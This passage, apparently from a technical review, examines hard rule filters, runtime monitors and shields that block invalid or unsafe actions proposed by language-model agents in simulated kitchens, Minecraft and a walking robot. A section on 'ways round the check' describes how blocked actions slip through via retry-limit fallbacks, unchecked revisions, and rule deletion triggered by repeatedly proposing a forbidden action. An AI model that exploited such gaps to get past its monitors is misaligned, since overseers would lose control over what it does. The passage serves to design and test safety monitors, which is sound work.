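SAGE can run the same check again just before each action, as a monitor. If an action still fails, SAGE replays the completed steps through the loop to recover the symbolic state, again without calling the model. The model then rewrites only the remaining steps of the failed sub-goal. For example, if a microwave door sticks and the agent also has to put an apple on the table, the steps for the apple don't change.

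### What the check costs

Bui and colleagues timed the gate on a Jetson AGX Orin, a small computer for robots. Checking a plan took a median of 0.008 milliseconds and a maximum of 0.017. A language model on the same computer takes several seconds to write a plan, so the check adds about a millionth to the total time. The checking time grows in proportion to the length of the plan, so the check would still add very little for longer plans.

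Rejections use far more compute than checks, because each one leads to another call to the model. SAGE makes one call to split the task into two to five sub-goals, one call to expand each sub-goal into steps, and one call for each revision. A task with three sub-goals takes four calls if the gate accepts everything and up to seven with revisions.

SAGE uses roughly seven times as many tokens in total as a planner that writes the whole plan in one call. Most of the increase probably comes from splitting the task into sub-goals, since a planner that did this without a gate used about as many as SAGE.

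Rewriting only the failed sub-goal saves calls. When Bui and colleagues made one action fail midway through each task, SAGE needed 1.18 calls on average to recover. Methods that rewrote the whole remaining plan needed between 2.87 and 3.71, and all of them recovered every time.

### Propose, check and retry

Wen and colleagues check one action at a time instead of a whole plan. Each of their rules is a short Python function of the form

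$$f_r(o_t, g_t, a_t) \rightarrow (c_r, m_r, u_r).$$

The function reads the latest observation $o_t$, a scene graph $g_t$ and the proposed action $a_t$. It returns a verdict $c_r$ (1 if the rule permits the action, 0 if not), an error message $m_r$ and a suggested correction $u_r$. The suggestion gives more help than SAGE's typed reasons, which identify the failed rule but not how to satisfy it. A language model wrote these functions from examples of failed actions, and the system tested them before use.

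The scene graph is the symbolic state, which a program rebuilds before every action from what the agent has seen so far. In ALFWorld, it records places, objects, the routes the agent has taken and where the agent first saw each object. The program also derives a shorter summary of the agent's position, the object in its hand, the places it can reach and the objects at the places it has observed. In WebShop, the rules instead use the page type and its clickable elements, and in TextCraft they use the recipes and the agent's inventory.

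Suppose the agent has seen mug 1 on countertop 1 and then walked to the microwave without picking it up. The graph places the mug on the countertop and the agent at microwave 1, with nothing in its hand. The loop might then go like this:

1. The model proposes "put mug 1 in/on microwave 1". A rule about what the agent is holding rejects this and suggests taking the mug first.
2. The model proposes "take mug 1 from countertop 1". A rule about location rejects this, because the agent is at the microwave.
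3. The model proposes "go to countertop 1". No rule objects, and the environment receives the action.

The two rejected proposals never reach the environment, so they use model calls but none of the agent's 50 steps. The agent can retry up to five times for each action. If the rules reject the last attempt too, the system executes it anyway, so this filter is hard only until the retries run out.

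The message matters because Wen and colleagues run the model at temperature 0, so it would most likely write the same action again if given the same prompt. Yang, Raman and colleagues (2024) describe a similar problem in *Plug in the Safety Chip* for models that sample their actions. If an action is blocked without an explanation, the model's preferences don't change and its next choice is likely to be similar. Their system therefore adds an explanation to the prompt after each block.

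### Rules about sequences

A filter can check the rules so far using only the present state. Other rules depend on what happened earlier, such as "enter the living room before the bathroom". An agent's current position doesn't show whether it has been in the living room.

Yang and colleagues write such rules in linear temporal logic (LTL), a notation for statements about sequences of events. Amir Pnueli proposed it for computer programs in 1977. LTL adds four operators to ordinary logic. $X$ means "at the next step", $F$ means "at some point", $G$ means "at every step", and $U$ means "until".

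A program converts each formula into an automaton, a set of states with rules for moving between them. The filter uses the automaton to keep track of what the agent has done. For the living room rule, one state means the agent has not been in the living room, and another means it has. In the first state, going into the bathroom is a violation. Going into the living room moves the automaton to the second state, where the bathroom is allowed. Before the agent acts, the monitor tests the proposed action on the automaton and blocks it if it leads to a violation.

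In an example from Yang and colleagues, an agent in the kitchen has to go to the toilet. It must enter the bedroom before the living room, and the living room before the bathroom. The model first proposes walking to the bathroom. The monitor blocks this, and the model gets an error message that the living room comes first. The model then proposes walking to the living room, which the monitor also blocks because the agent hasn't been in the bedroom. On the third attempt, the model writes a plan that goes through the bedroom, living room and bathroom to the toilet.

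A language model writes these error messages. It receives the rules, the blocked action and the facts that the action would have changed, and explains why the action was blocked. It doesn't decide which actions to block, because Yang and colleagues consider language models too unreliable to judge whether an action breaks a rule. A bad explanation can therefore waste a retry, but it can't let a forbidden action through.

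Some rules can't be broken by any single action. One rule in the tests is "You must close the fridge if you have ever opened it." An agent that opens the fridge and walks away hasn't violated this yet, since it can still come back and close it. The monitor therefore allows any action that leaves a way to satisfy the rule later. When the agent declares that it has finished, the monitor instead requires the automaton to be in a state where the agent has met all its obligations, so it doesn't let the agent finish while the fridge is still open.

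Temporal rules can work alongside ordinary preconditions. For tests on Spot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot, Yang and colleagues added a separate precondition checker that made "pick up mail" unavailable whenever the robot wasn't near the mail. The automaton still enforced the temporal rules.

Gokhale, Srivastava and Bullo (2025), in *LogicGuard*, use the same notation for household tasks and for mining diamonds in Minecraft. One of their rules is

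$$G(\neg\,\text{iron\_pickaxe\_equipped} \rightarrow X(\neg\,\text{mine\_diamond})).$$

The formula means that at every step, if the agent does not have an iron pickaxe equipped, its next action must not be to mine a diamond. The sign $\neg$ means "not", and the arrow means "if … then". When the model proposes a forbidden action, a verifier returns the violated rule, and the model has to choose again. Between episodes, a second language model reads the record and can add or remove rules.

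Despite the notation, this rule is an ordinary precondition, because it links the present state to the next action. Every rule the second model writes has the same form, $G(\phi_s \Rightarrow X(\phi_a))$, where $\phi_s$ describes the state and $\phi_a$ allows or forbids an action. These rules can't express "living room before bathroom" unless the symbolic state includes a fact such as "has visited the living room". This limitation matters less in Minecraft, where the agent's inventory already records much of what it has done.

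Some of these rules require a particular action instead of only blocking a bad one. One requires an agent that has logs but no planks to craft planks next, which rules out every other action. To keep rules from being too strict, Gokhale and colleagues delete a rule once the agent has triggered it more than a set number of times. This frees the agent from mistaken rules, but a model can also get past a correct rule by repeatedly proposing the blocked action, so each rule is a hard filter only up to that number of attempts.

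A temporal rule can also take effect while the model is generating its output. *MENTOR* (2026) does this for agents that use software tools instead of handling objects. It compiles its LTL rules into a graph that marks, at each point in a task, which tool calls are unsafe and which would bring the agent closer to meeting its obligations. In one version, the agent receives this information as text along with a tool's output. The other version also masks the tokens of unsafe calls and raises the probability of the helpful ones. The same rules therefore produce both a hard filter (the mask) and soft preferences (the text and the raised probabilities).

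## Where do the rules come from, and how are they tested?

Every filter needs a list of rules, and a person or a program has to write it. The table shows four ways to do this.

| Source of the rules | Example | Raw material | How the designers checked the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person writes them | Bui and colleagues | The robot's list of actions | Compared them with rules learned from data |
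| A language model infers them from failed actions | Wen and colleagues | Logs of accepted and refused actions | Discarded any rule that blocked an accepted action |
| A program mines them from demonstrations | Liu and colleagues | Expert logs and a database of general knowledge | Set a minimum frequency |
| A language model fills in templates | Zhao and colleagues | Logs of failed and successful episodes | Replayed each rule over the logs |

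A good rule blocks actions that would fail and allows the others, so testing it requires examples of both. Several of the problems below arise because the designers had examples of only one kind.

### Rules written by hand

Bui and colleagues wrote SAGE's 250 or so lines from the action definitions in their AI2-THOR planning software. Whoever writes the rules lists each verb's preconditions and effects. Bui and colleagues argue that this doesn't take an expert, because any interface with a fixed list of actions already includes both. This is probably true of simulators, but the manual for a real robot arm may document a "grasp" command without the conditions under which a grasp will work.

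Someone has to repeat this work for each new set of actions, unless a program can learn the rules from data. Bui and colleagues tested this with a program that probes an environment, records the state, the action and whether it succeeded, and infers which facts must all hold for each action to succeed. It recovered 14 of their 16 hand-written rules in iTHOR, the AI2-THOR rooms for which they had written them, and 13 in ProcTHOR, which generates new houses automatically. On ALFWorld, the learned rules scored 0.89 out of 1 on data that the program hadn't used for learning. The learned rules worked about as well as the hand-written ones. Deleting rules at random made the filter worse only gradually.

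Learning preconditions this way requires the agent to attempt actions that fail. Failure has almost no consequences in a simulator, but a robot might have to bump into a closed fridge to learn that it needs to open the door.

A language model can also write the rules from general knowledge, without logs. *TESS* (Xu, Yang et al., 2026) has a model write two Python functions for each type of action in VirtualHome, one for its preconditions and one for its effects. The set of functions stays small because VirtualHome has only a few dozen action types and opening a fridge works much like opening a cabinet. The prompt explains how the program represents the state and gives one example function written by a person. The model may still write a rule that is plausible in general but false in the given environment, as ViPlan's empty-hand rule would be in ALFWorld.

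### Rules inferred from failed actions

Wen and colleagues avoid this risk by starting from what the environment actually did. They had an agent without a filter attempt 50 ALFWorld training tasks, none of which were in the test set. This gave them 644 accepted and 159 refused actions, which they turned into rules as follows:

1. A language model reads accepted and refused actions, along with any rules it already has. Its prompt asks for rules about when an action fails. The rules can't mention specific objects, and each has to include a method for checking it against the state. The model also has to fix any existing rule that conflicts with the examples.
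2. The model turns each rule into a Python function. On ALFWorld, this produced 17 candidates.
3. A program runs every candidate on all 803 actions and discards any that blocks even one accepted action. This left 15.
4. The program keeps the rule that blocks the most refused actions and sets those actions aside. It then keeps the rule that blocks the most of the remaining refused actions, and continues until no rule adds anything. This left 6.

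The last step is called greedy coverage. Suppose rule A blocks 60 refused actions, rule B blocks 50 and rule C blocks 20. If A also blocks 45 of B's 50, and C has no overlap with either, the program picks A first and then C, because C adds 20 more actions and B would add only 5.

The six surviving rules mostly cover what the agent is holding and which locations it can reach when it places, opens or takes something. The same procedure produced two rules for WebShop and three for TextCraft. One of the WebShop rules checks whether the current page allows a search.

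A short list is easy for a person to read, but greedy coverage dropped nine rules only because they were redundant on these logs. In a new kitchen, one of those rules might have caught a mistake that the remaining rules miss.

*WALL-E 2.0* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) chooses rules in a similar way but counts the wrong predictions they correct. A language model predicts whether each action will succeed, and a program compares the predictions with what happened. The program keeps the rules that correct the most wrong predictions, up to a fixed number. In Mars, a Minecraft-like survival game with altered mechanics, the share of wrong predictions that the rules corrected rose from 0 to 92.3 per cent as the agent gained experience.

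This method drops a correct rule if the model already predicts the outcomes that rule covers. That suits WALL-E 2.0, where the rules supplement the model's own predictions. A filter used alone would also need the dropped rules, because a model may propose putting a mug in a closed microwave even if it can predict that the action will fail. The selection formula also doesn't penalize a rule for blocking accepted actions, which Wen and colleagues guard against in their third step.

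Entries in the memory of *RPMS* (2026), another ALFWorld system, show why that step matters. One entry describes how to cool an object in the fridge and has a confidence of 1.0 after a single success, but even an action that fails 95 per cent of the time sometimes succeeds on the first try. Another entry, stored after an agent failed to take a potato from a countertop, says "must be at location and container must be open before taking". A countertop can't be open, so a filter that enforced this rule literally would never let the agent take anything from one. The rule would do little harm as advice in a prompt. Checking it against logs of accepted actions would reveal the error if the logs included an agent taking something from a countertop.

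### What does zero false blocks in 644 actions show?

The six ALFWorld rules blocked none of the 644 accepted actions. This doesn't mean they never block a legitimate action. Suppose each legitimate action has an independent probability $q$ of being blocked. The chance of seeing no false blocks in 644 actions is then $(1-q)^{644}$. The 95 per cent upper limit is the value of $q$ at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

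$$(1-q)^{644} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q = 1 - 0.05^{1/644} \approx 0.0046.$$

The logs are therefore compatible with a false block rate of up to about 0.5 per cent per action. Dividing 3 by the number of actions gives the approximate upper limit. The limit is about 1.6 per cent for WebShop, with 190 accepted actions, and about 0.6 per cent for TextCraft, with 497.

At the upper limit of 0.5 per cent, an agent that proposes 30 legitimate actions has about a 13 per cent chance of at least one false block. The episode can still succeed, since the agent may find another way, and this system executes the blocked action anyway once the retries run out.

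The real limit is higher than 0.5 per cent, because Wen and colleagues used the same data to select the rules. A rule that blocks 0.5 per cent of legitimate actions has about a 4 per cent chance of getting through all 644 without a false block. If all 17 candidates were this bad and their errors were independent, there would be about a 50 per cent chance that at least one got through. A standard correction for testing 17 candidates raises the limit for each rule to about 0.9 per cent. Even that is too low, because the language model had examples from these logs when it wrote the rules, and it revised those that didn't fit.

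The fix is to run the final rules on logs that were not used to write or choose them. Wen and colleagues tested the whole agent on separate tasks, but they measured success, refused actions and episode length, which reflect false blocks only indirectly.

The 644 actions are also less informative than 644 independent ones, because they come from only 50 tasks and an agent repeats much the same actions in one kitchen. They also include many types of action, and a rule about opening things is tested only when the agent opens something. If, hypothetically, 60 of the 644 were openings, the upper limit on the rate of false blocks for openings would be about 5 per cent.

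Changing the tasks weakens the limit further, because the logs only cover situations that the original agent got into. If that agent never opened a container while holding something, the logs would contain no counterexample to the empty-hand rule. The rule would then block another agent from opening a microwave while holding an egg. An agent that plans differently can run into this problem even in the same kitchen.

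Learning rules can also lead to poor results when a world has unfamiliar mechanics. *OntoAct* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2026) retested several systems in Mars worlds with altered mechanics. NeSyC learned conditions so restrictive that it couldn't plan, and its agent kept waiting. WALL-E solved 129 of 134 ALFWorld tasks in the same study, but in the altered worlds it scored lower on average than a plain agent with no learned rules.

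OntoAct accepts a rule only if it fits a fixed vocabulary of object types and relations and cites the records that support it. The citations make it easier for a person to trace a bad rule to its source, but a rule that cites genuine records can still be too broad.

### Filling in templates

Zhao and colleagues limit the language model to picking one of six templates and filling in the blanks, rather than writing code. A fixed program then turns the result into a guard, a small filter for one type of task.

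| Template | What it does |
|---|---|
| Required order | Blocks an action until another has happened, such as focusing on the thermometer first |
| Empty repetition | Blocks an immediate repeat of an action that changed nothing |
| Effect already present | Blocks choosing an option again, or switching back and forth between two options |
| No return | Blocks going back to a place the agent has visited since a certain action |
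| Relevance | Limits a type of action to the objects that the goal mentions |
| Vague reference | Works out which object a phrase like "the substance" refers to |

Each blank in a template accepts only certain kinds of value, so the program can reject malformed rules before anyone tests them. But a rule that doesn't fit a template can't be written. None of the six templates directly expresses the rule that a container must be open. The required-order template could be used to make the agent open the microwave before putting something in, but it enforces the order only once, so the rule would still count as satisfied if someone closed the door again.

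The method also needs failures to learn from. The agent in this study failed too rarely on ALFWorld for the method to produce any rules there.

### Replay testing

Before using a guard, Zhao and colleagues run it over recorded episodes to see which actions it would have blocked. They compute three numbers for each guard $g$. The first is the share of failed episodes in which the guard would have stepped in:

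$$\operatorname{cov}(g) = \frac{\text{failed episodes in which } g \text{ blocks at least one action}}{\text{all failed episodes}}$$

A guard that does nothing is useless, so this has to be at least 0.3. The next number measures how often the guard gets in the way:

$$\operatorname{eff}(g) = \frac{\text{effective actions that } g \text{ blocks}}{\text{all effective actions}}$$

$\operatorname{eff}(g)$ is the block rate among effective actions, which are those that change what the agent observes, and it can be at most 0.15. These actions come from successful episodes and from failed ones that still scored reasonably well. Leaving out actions that changed nothing is sensible, because a rule against empty repetition is meant to block them. $\operatorname{ok}(g)$ is the block rate in successful episodes alone, and it can be at most 0.10.

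Suppose a guard steps in during 4 of 10 failed episodes, blocks 12 of 200 effective actions, and has a block rate of 5 per cent in successful episodes. Its scores are 0.4, 0.06 and 0.05, so it passes. Wen and colleagues use a stricter test, which would discard the guard for blocking even one action that the environment had accepted. One reason to be more lenient is that even a successful episode can contain wasted steps that a good guard should block. But a guard could still pass while blocking 15 per cent of effective actions, which could be a serious nuisance.

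If a guard fails the test, the model gets examples of useful actions the guard blocked and wasted steps it missed, then tries again, for up to three rounds. The test needs no model calls or new episodes, because a guard always makes the same decision in the same situation. A written lesson can't be tested this way because its effect depends on how the model responds to it, so testing it requires running the agent again. Even for a guard, a replay can't show what the agent would have done after being blocked, and its next action might have been worse.

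The test separated good guards from bad ones. On held-out ScienceWorld episodes, the rate of harmful blocking was 6.5 per cent for accepted candidates and 23.1 per cent for rejected ones. For the most severe cases, which Zhao and colleagues call catastrophic, the rates were 0.2 and 10.0 per cent. The best single predictor of harm was $\operatorname{eff}(g)$, which was higher for the harmful candidate in about 97 per cent of pairings of a harmful candidate with a harmless one.

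A guard that passes the test can still do harm. In a comparison on another set of candidates, the harmful rate was 18.8 per cent with the full test and 31.6 per cent without the limit on $\operatorname{eff}(g)$. Removing the limit on $\operatorname{ok}(g)$ changed nothing, because there were so few successful episodes to check against.

Failed episodes were also scarce, typically two per candidate. With two episodes, $\operatorname{cov}(g)$ can only be 0, 0.5 or 1, so a guard meets the threshold of 0.3 if it blocks something in at least one of them. Even so, 71 per cent of the rejected candidates blocked nothing in any failed episode, because the model had described the problem in words but filled in a template that didn't catch it. The method produced rules for only 10 of the 30 ScienceWorld task types.

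The results also vary between runs. When Zhao and colleagues repeated the procedure three times with the same evidence, the model picked the same templates every time for only 2 of 20 task types. The finished guards still matched on 86 per cent of their decisions. A designer should therefore keep the guard that passed the test, because another run may produce a different one.

On WebShop, the learned guards gave the same result as hand-written ones on all 1,307 test actions. For the ScienceWorld rules about "focus on", the learned guards blocked 81 per cent of the actions that the hand-written ones blocked, and none that the hand-written ones allowed.

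An early experiment on WebShop shows why a model needs examples of success as well as failure to write rules. Given only failed episodes, the model produced a candidate rule that wrongly blocked 61.4 per cent of successful ones. This may have happened because shoppers who fail go back to the search page and open several products, but so do many who succeed. Failed episodes alone aren't enough to identify which of these actions caused the trouble. Zhao and colleagues now always include successful episodes in the evidence.

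### Habits and physical preconditions

Expert demonstrations have the opposite gap, because experts rarely do anything that fails and their logs therefore contain little evidence of which actions would have gone wrong.

Liu and colleagues take two kinds of rule from expert logs in ScienceWorld. Their behavioural rules are about the order of actions. A language model first rewrites each log entry in a standard form. A program then looks at the five actions before each occurrence of an action $\alpha$, and computes how often another action $\beta$ appears among them:

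$$P(\beta \mid \alpha) = \frac{\text{number of times } \beta \text{ appears in these windows}}{\text{total number of actions in these windows}}$$

If this exceeds a threshold $\delta$, the filter requires $\beta$ before $\alpha$. When the agent proposes $\alpha$, the filter blocks it unless all the required actions appear somewhere in the agent's history.

This formula measures how common an action is, not how necessary it is. Suppose that in the five actions before putting a mug in the microwave, every expert opens the microwave once and examines the mug twice. Opening the microwave scores 1/5, or 0.2, and examining the mug scores 0.4. Any threshold low enough to require opening the microwave would also require examining the mug.

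The beehive task from earlier shows another problem. In its feedback, OntoGuard requires the agent to wait before it opens the hive, but the task needs flowers, and the experts waited in order to get them. If the filter only checks for a "wait" in the history, an agent that waited once could open the hive before anything had flowered. An agent whose plants flowered while it did something else would be blocked until it waited unnecessarily. A rule that checks the symbolic state for flowers avoids both errors.

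A physical precondition is a much better basis for a hard rule than a habit. It applies however the agent goes about the task, and it's easy to test, because a single accepted action that violates it proves it wrong. Enforcing it also does little harm, since the environment would have rejected the action anyway. A filter that enforces a habit may block an action that would have worked. Liu and colleagues report that their filter can block valid shortcuts that no expert took, and they suspect that it also blocks correct but unusual ways of wiring a circuit.

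Some rules fall between physical constraints and habits. The ScienceWorld rule about focusing on the thermometer first isn't physical, but failed episodes show that the wrong order can end the task. Before making a rule hard, a designer should therefore look for evidence of what happens when an agent breaks it, which expert demonstrations almost never contain.

OntoGuard's other rules describe the environment, such as what an object can be used for and what has to be true before it changes. A program learns them by comparing the state before and after each expert action. For objects the experts' logs don't cover, a language model looks up facts in ConceptNet, a public database of everyday knowledge.

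Liu and colleagues tested how much the expert logs contribute by varying the amount given to the system on four ScienceWorld tasks. The table gives averages over the four tasks.

| | Ran without an error | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plain agent without a filter | 73.6% | 56.8% |
| Filter with ConceptNet only | 91.0% | 57.3% |
| Filter with ConceptNet and all expert logs | 92.0% | 85.8% |

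General knowledge about objects was enough to prevent most errors, but it barely helped the agent reach the goal. The expert logs helped it reach the goal but prevented few errors, so they seem to have contributed mainly advice on how to do the task. A designer could put that advice in the prompt instead, where it would still guide the agent but wouldn't stop it from trying a different wiring.

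## What does a hard filter guarantee?

A hard filter guarantees that every action the agent executes satisfies the rules in the symbolic state at that moment. If $\sigma_t$ is the symbolic state before step $t$, and $a_t$ is the action that reaches the environment, then

$$G(\sigma_t, a_t) = 1 \quad \text{for every } t.$$

A hard filter guarantees that the agent never executes a forbidden action. This holds for any language model because it doesn't depend on the model's probabilities, although a weak model can waste retries. The guarantee covers only the rules and the symbolic state, so it holds in a real kitchen only if further conditions are met.

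### The proof

Albinhassan and colleagues prove the guarantee for whole plans by induction:

1. The plan starts in the initial symbolic state $s_0$. It contains no actions yet, so nothing in it breaks a rule.
2. Suppose the first $i$ actions are valid and lead to the symbolic state $s_i$. The decoder only lets the model write an action whose preconditions hold in $s_i$, so the next action is valid too.
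3. The program applies that action's effects, which gives $s_{i+1}$, and the argument repeats from step 2.

A hard filter reduces the risk of breaking a rule to zero at each step, so a finished plan is valid from start to end, however long it is. With a soft preference, a small risk at each step adds up over an episode.

The same argument works in the real world only if the rules list every relevant precondition and predict each action's effects correctly. The initial facts also have to be true, and each name has to refer to the right object, so that "mug 1" is the mug the robot will grasp. Albinhassan and colleagues' agent carries out its plan without looking again, so the proof also assumes that nobody moves anything in the meantime. A filter that updates its state before every action depends much less on that assumption.

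Finally, every action must pass the check before it reaches the environment. Constrained decoding ensures this by design, but several systems that check actions after the model has proposed them don't ensure it.

### Rules that leave something out

In the simulator, 71 per cent of SAGE's steps succeeded, compared with 60 per cent for the other planners that Bui and colleagues tested. SAGE had 17 times fewer precondition failures than a planner that writes the whole plan in one call. Most of the remaining 29 per cent therefore probably failed for reasons that SAGE's five state fields don't cover. For example, the rule for opening a cupboard requires the agent to have found it, but not to be close enough to reach the handle. One failed step can also cause later ones to fail.

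Some failures have causes that the rules don't cover. In Minecraft, LogicGuard reduced the share of failed actions from 23 to 4.5 per cent. Gokhale and colleagues attribute the remaining failures to errors in the software that plans the character's route. Even if the rule that mining a diamond requires an iron pickaxe is correct, the agent can still get stuck on the way to the diamond.

Zhao and colleagues call their guarantee "local to the represented constraint". Adding rules extends the guarantee, but testing on logs can't show that the list of rules is complete.

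### A symbolic state that doesn't match the room

Albinhassan and colleagues traced each failed task to its earliest cause. Averaged over three model sizes, the agent failed about 2.3 per cent of VirtualHome tasks and 4.5 per cent of ALFWorld tasks because it had built an incomplete or incorrect initial state. This caused every failure in VirtualHome. In ALFWorld, the agent failed another 1.0 per cent of tasks despite having a usable state. A typical problem was a small object that was hard to see, such as a fork that blended into the tabletop.

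The agent has a strict standard for recording where things are. Before it records that a mug is in a cupboard, it has to locate the mug from several viewpoints or interact with it successfully, for instance by briefly picking it up and putting it back. The model's output from a single image is not enough. The standard should make false facts rarer, but probably makes missing facts more common.

The two kinds of error have different consequences. If the fork is missing from the state, the agent can't plan to use it, so it fails the task without trying anything invalid. If the state wrongly lists a closed microwave as open, the filter lets the agent try to put the mug in. The published figures combine both kinds, so the 4.5 per cent isn't an invalid action rate.

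### Ways round the check

Wen and colleagues' retry limit breaks the guarantee, because an action with $G = 0$ still goes ahead once the retries run out. ALFWorld refused 11.81 per cent of the agent's actions with the filter and 26.33 per cent without it. At an average of 14.6 steps per episode, the filtered agent still had about 1.7 actions refused per episode.

The refused actions could have come from the fallback, from gaps in the six rules or from errors in the symbolic state. Wen and colleagues don't separate these causes. In one of their smaller tests, on 50 tasks, the invalid action rate fell from 11.00 to 4.66 per cent when they put rules in the prompt as well as in the filter. If these were the same rules, the filter was already checking for the mistakes that disappeared, and many of them had presumably got through via the fallback. But the rules in the prompt may also have reduced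 the model's mistakes in general.

A designer could find out why the environment refused an action by running the filter on every action just before execution and logging the result. If the filter had rejected the action, the fallback caused the failure. If the filter had allowed it, the filter's rules or its information about the state were wrong.

SAGE has a similar gap in its planning stage. If a sub-goal's steps fail the last allowed check, the model revises them once more, and the new version goes into the plan unchecked. When SAGE repairs a plan after a failure, it checks the new steps once and accepts one revision without checking it. Running the monitor before each action closes this gap. In tests, the monitor raised SAGE's step success by 0.02, which is consistent with a few bad steps having reached the plan, and raised an unchecked planner's step success by 0.11.

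By contrast, Zhao and colleagues' guards kept blocking violations after the agent ran out of retries. In ScienceWorld, the agent used up both retries in 111 of the 171 cases where a guard blocked it, but no episode contained a violation of the rules about "focus on". In WebShop, one episode in 100 contained a violation, which shouldn't be possible if no action can bypass the guard.

For the guarantee to hold, a fallback therefore has to pass the check itself.

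### What a check of one step can't promise

Even a perfect check of each action doesn't ensure the agent reaches its goal. When Albinhassan and colleagues restricted a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model to valid actions but turned off search, the model solved only 32.3 per cent of ALFWorld tasks.

The agent can also reach a dead end through a series of valid actions. Suppose a robot starts at its charger with six units of charge, and every action, including waiting, uses one unit. The only rule is that the charge must never reach zero away from the charger. A filter that checks one step ahead lets the robot walk five steps away, because it still has one unit left. Going back, going on and waiting would then all break the rule, so the filter blocks all three and the robot is stranded. The fourth step had already made it impossible to return, because it left the robot four steps from the charger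 with two units of charge, but the filter allowed that step because it didn't break the rule.

Some risks grow even when no single action is wrong. *RoboSafe* (2025) gives the example of a hot stove left on for a long time, a type of risk that existing safeguards for embodied agents tend to overlook. Turning on the stove and leaving the kitchen are both allowed, so a filter that checks each action separately blocks neither.

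### Shields that look ahead

A shield blocks actions that could make a later violation unavoidable. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) compares this to a car approaching a cliff, which has to brake long before the edge, while nothing is visibly wrong yet.

The shield treats the problem as a game. At each step, the environment makes a move, such as putting an obstacle in the way, and the agent responds. The agent wins if it stays in safe states forever. The winning region is the set of states from which it can always do this, whatever the environment does. A standard way to find this region is to start with all the safe states, $F$, and repeatedly remove those from which the agent might be forced out:

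$$W_0 = F, \qquad W_{k+1} = \{\, q \in W_k : \text{for every } e \text{ there is an } a \text{ with } \delta(q,e,a) \in W_k \,\}.$$

Here $e$ is the environment's move, $a$ is the agent's action and $\delta$ gives the next state. When a round removes nothing, the remaining states are the winning region. The shield allows only actions that keep the agent inside that region.

In the battery example, the winning region contains the states where the robot has at least as many units of charge as steps to the charger:

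| Steps from charger | Charge | Check of one step | Shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | Allows another step away | Allows another step away |
| 3 | 3 | Allows another step away | Allows only the way back |
| 4 | 2 | Allows another step away | Robot never gets here |
| 5 | 1 | Blocks every action | Robot never gets here |

Every state in the winning region has at least one action that stays inside it. If the agent starts inside the region, the shield can therefore always keep it there, which prevents both dead ends and empty action sets.

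Alshiekh and colleagues require a shield to ensure that the agent never breaks the specification (correctness) and to forbid only actions that could endanger safety (minimum interference). A shield can mask unsafe actions before the agent chooses or replace an unsafe choice with a safe action afterward.

Looking ahead requires a model of how the environment behaves. The model can be coarse, but it has to be conservative, meaning it includes everything the real environment might do. Suppose a carpet might make any action use two units of charge. The robot then needs two units for every step home, so the shield turns it back after one step instead of three, even if there is no carpet. A model that leaves out the carpet would let the robot go farther, but could leave it stranded.

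*Follow the STARs* (2025) describes minimal interference differently, as intervening if and only if a violation is certain to follow. Taken literally, that definition would allow the robot's second step, because the carpet might not be there. Designers should therefore check which definition a shield uses.

Alshiekh and colleagues also limit their shields to safety rules, rules that an agent can only break at a definite moment. "Turn off the stove eventually" isn't one, but it becomes one with a deadline, such as ten minutes. A shield can then make the agent go back to the kitchen in time.

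### A shield on a walking robot

*SafeTap* (Rodríguez and Sánchez, 2026) applies this idea to a simulated four-legged robot controlled by a language model. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, translates commands such as "trot slowly and turn left" into a string of bits that specifies the gait, speed, turning and posture. Another string describes the terrain, slope, obstacles, wind and battery. The rules include a maximum speed level of 3 on slippery ground and bans on galloping on steep slopes and jumping when the battery is low.

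A program builds the shield from these rules in advance, using reactive synthesis, which constructs a system that satisfies a specification however the environment behaves, within any limits the specification assumes. For instance, the specification can assume that the slope changes by at most two levels per step. While the robot walks, the shield looks up each proposed action and replaces it if necessary.

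The same technique could produce a complete controller without a language model. Rodríguez and Sánchez decided against this because a finite model can't capture terrain and foot contact faithfully. The controller would be too cautious, rely on a drastically simplified model of the world, or be too large to compute. A shield only needs to model the parts of the world that its rules cover.

They tested four versions of the robot in 120 scenarios each, with 1,000 steps per scenario. The table gives the total number of violations.

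| Who gives the commands | Without the shield | With the shield |
|---|---|---|
| A person | 495 | 0 |
| A language model | 560 | 0 |
| A language model that receives explanations of its violations | 356 | 0 |

The proof predicts the zeros, so they mainly confirm that the program works as intended. They don't show that a physical robot would stay upright, because the simulator provides the terrain and slope in exactly the form the rules use. Rodríguez and Sánchez list sensor noise and foot contact among the problems they still have to solve for real hardware.

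The shield takes about 0.1 of the 20 milliseconds the robot has for each step. The language model's reported time is under 4 milliseconds, far faster than a hosted model normally answers, so the timings may not reflect a live system.

The shield also made the robot slower. In a test with odd commands such as "Show us how nervous you are", the shield intervened about 7 per cent of the time, and the robot's average speed fell from 10.95 to 7.08 on a scale up to 15. If the shield changed 7 per cent of the steps, that alone could lower the average by only about one level, so the robot must also have moved more slowly on steps the shield left alone. Minimum interference limits which actions a shield changes, but not how much those changes affect the robot's overall behaviour.

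### When the rules leave no action

Filters that learn their rules one at a time usually have no winning region, and rules that are reasonable individually can together block every action. Zhao and colleagues tested this by combining verified rules for ScienceWorld. A task's own rules blocked 35 per cent of actions, large sets of compatible rules blocked 45 per cent, and sets with overlapping scopes blocked 51 per cent. The overlapping sets blocked more than half of the actions in 37 per cent of episodes.

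Gokhale and colleagues prove that LogicGuard can learn at most $N$ rules from a record of $N$ steps if every state is to keep at least one admissible action. In outline, each step contributes one condition on the state and one action, and a rule can either require or forbid that action. This gives up to $2N$ rules, but requiring and forbidding the same action in the same state would leave no admissible action, so at most $N$ of them can be used together.

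The theorem only limits the number of rules, and staying within that limit doesn't ensure that the agent always has an allowed action. Suppose an agent has three possible actions in some state, visits that state three times in a 20-step episode and fails with a different action each time. Three rules that forbid those actions are well within the limit of 20, but they leave the agent with nothing it can do in that state.

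LogicGuard therefore falls back on a minimal set of hand-written rules in any state where the learned rules eliminate every action. The second language model later revises the learned rules. The fallback lets the agent act, but only the hand-written rules constrain it in that state.

Another solution is to always keep one action available. The shield for software agents in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) always permits HALT, on the assumption that stopping leads to a state that is safe and stays safe. This assumption is often reasonable for software, but less so for a robot that is halfway through a jump or has left a pan on a lit stove.

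### What soft preferences offer instead

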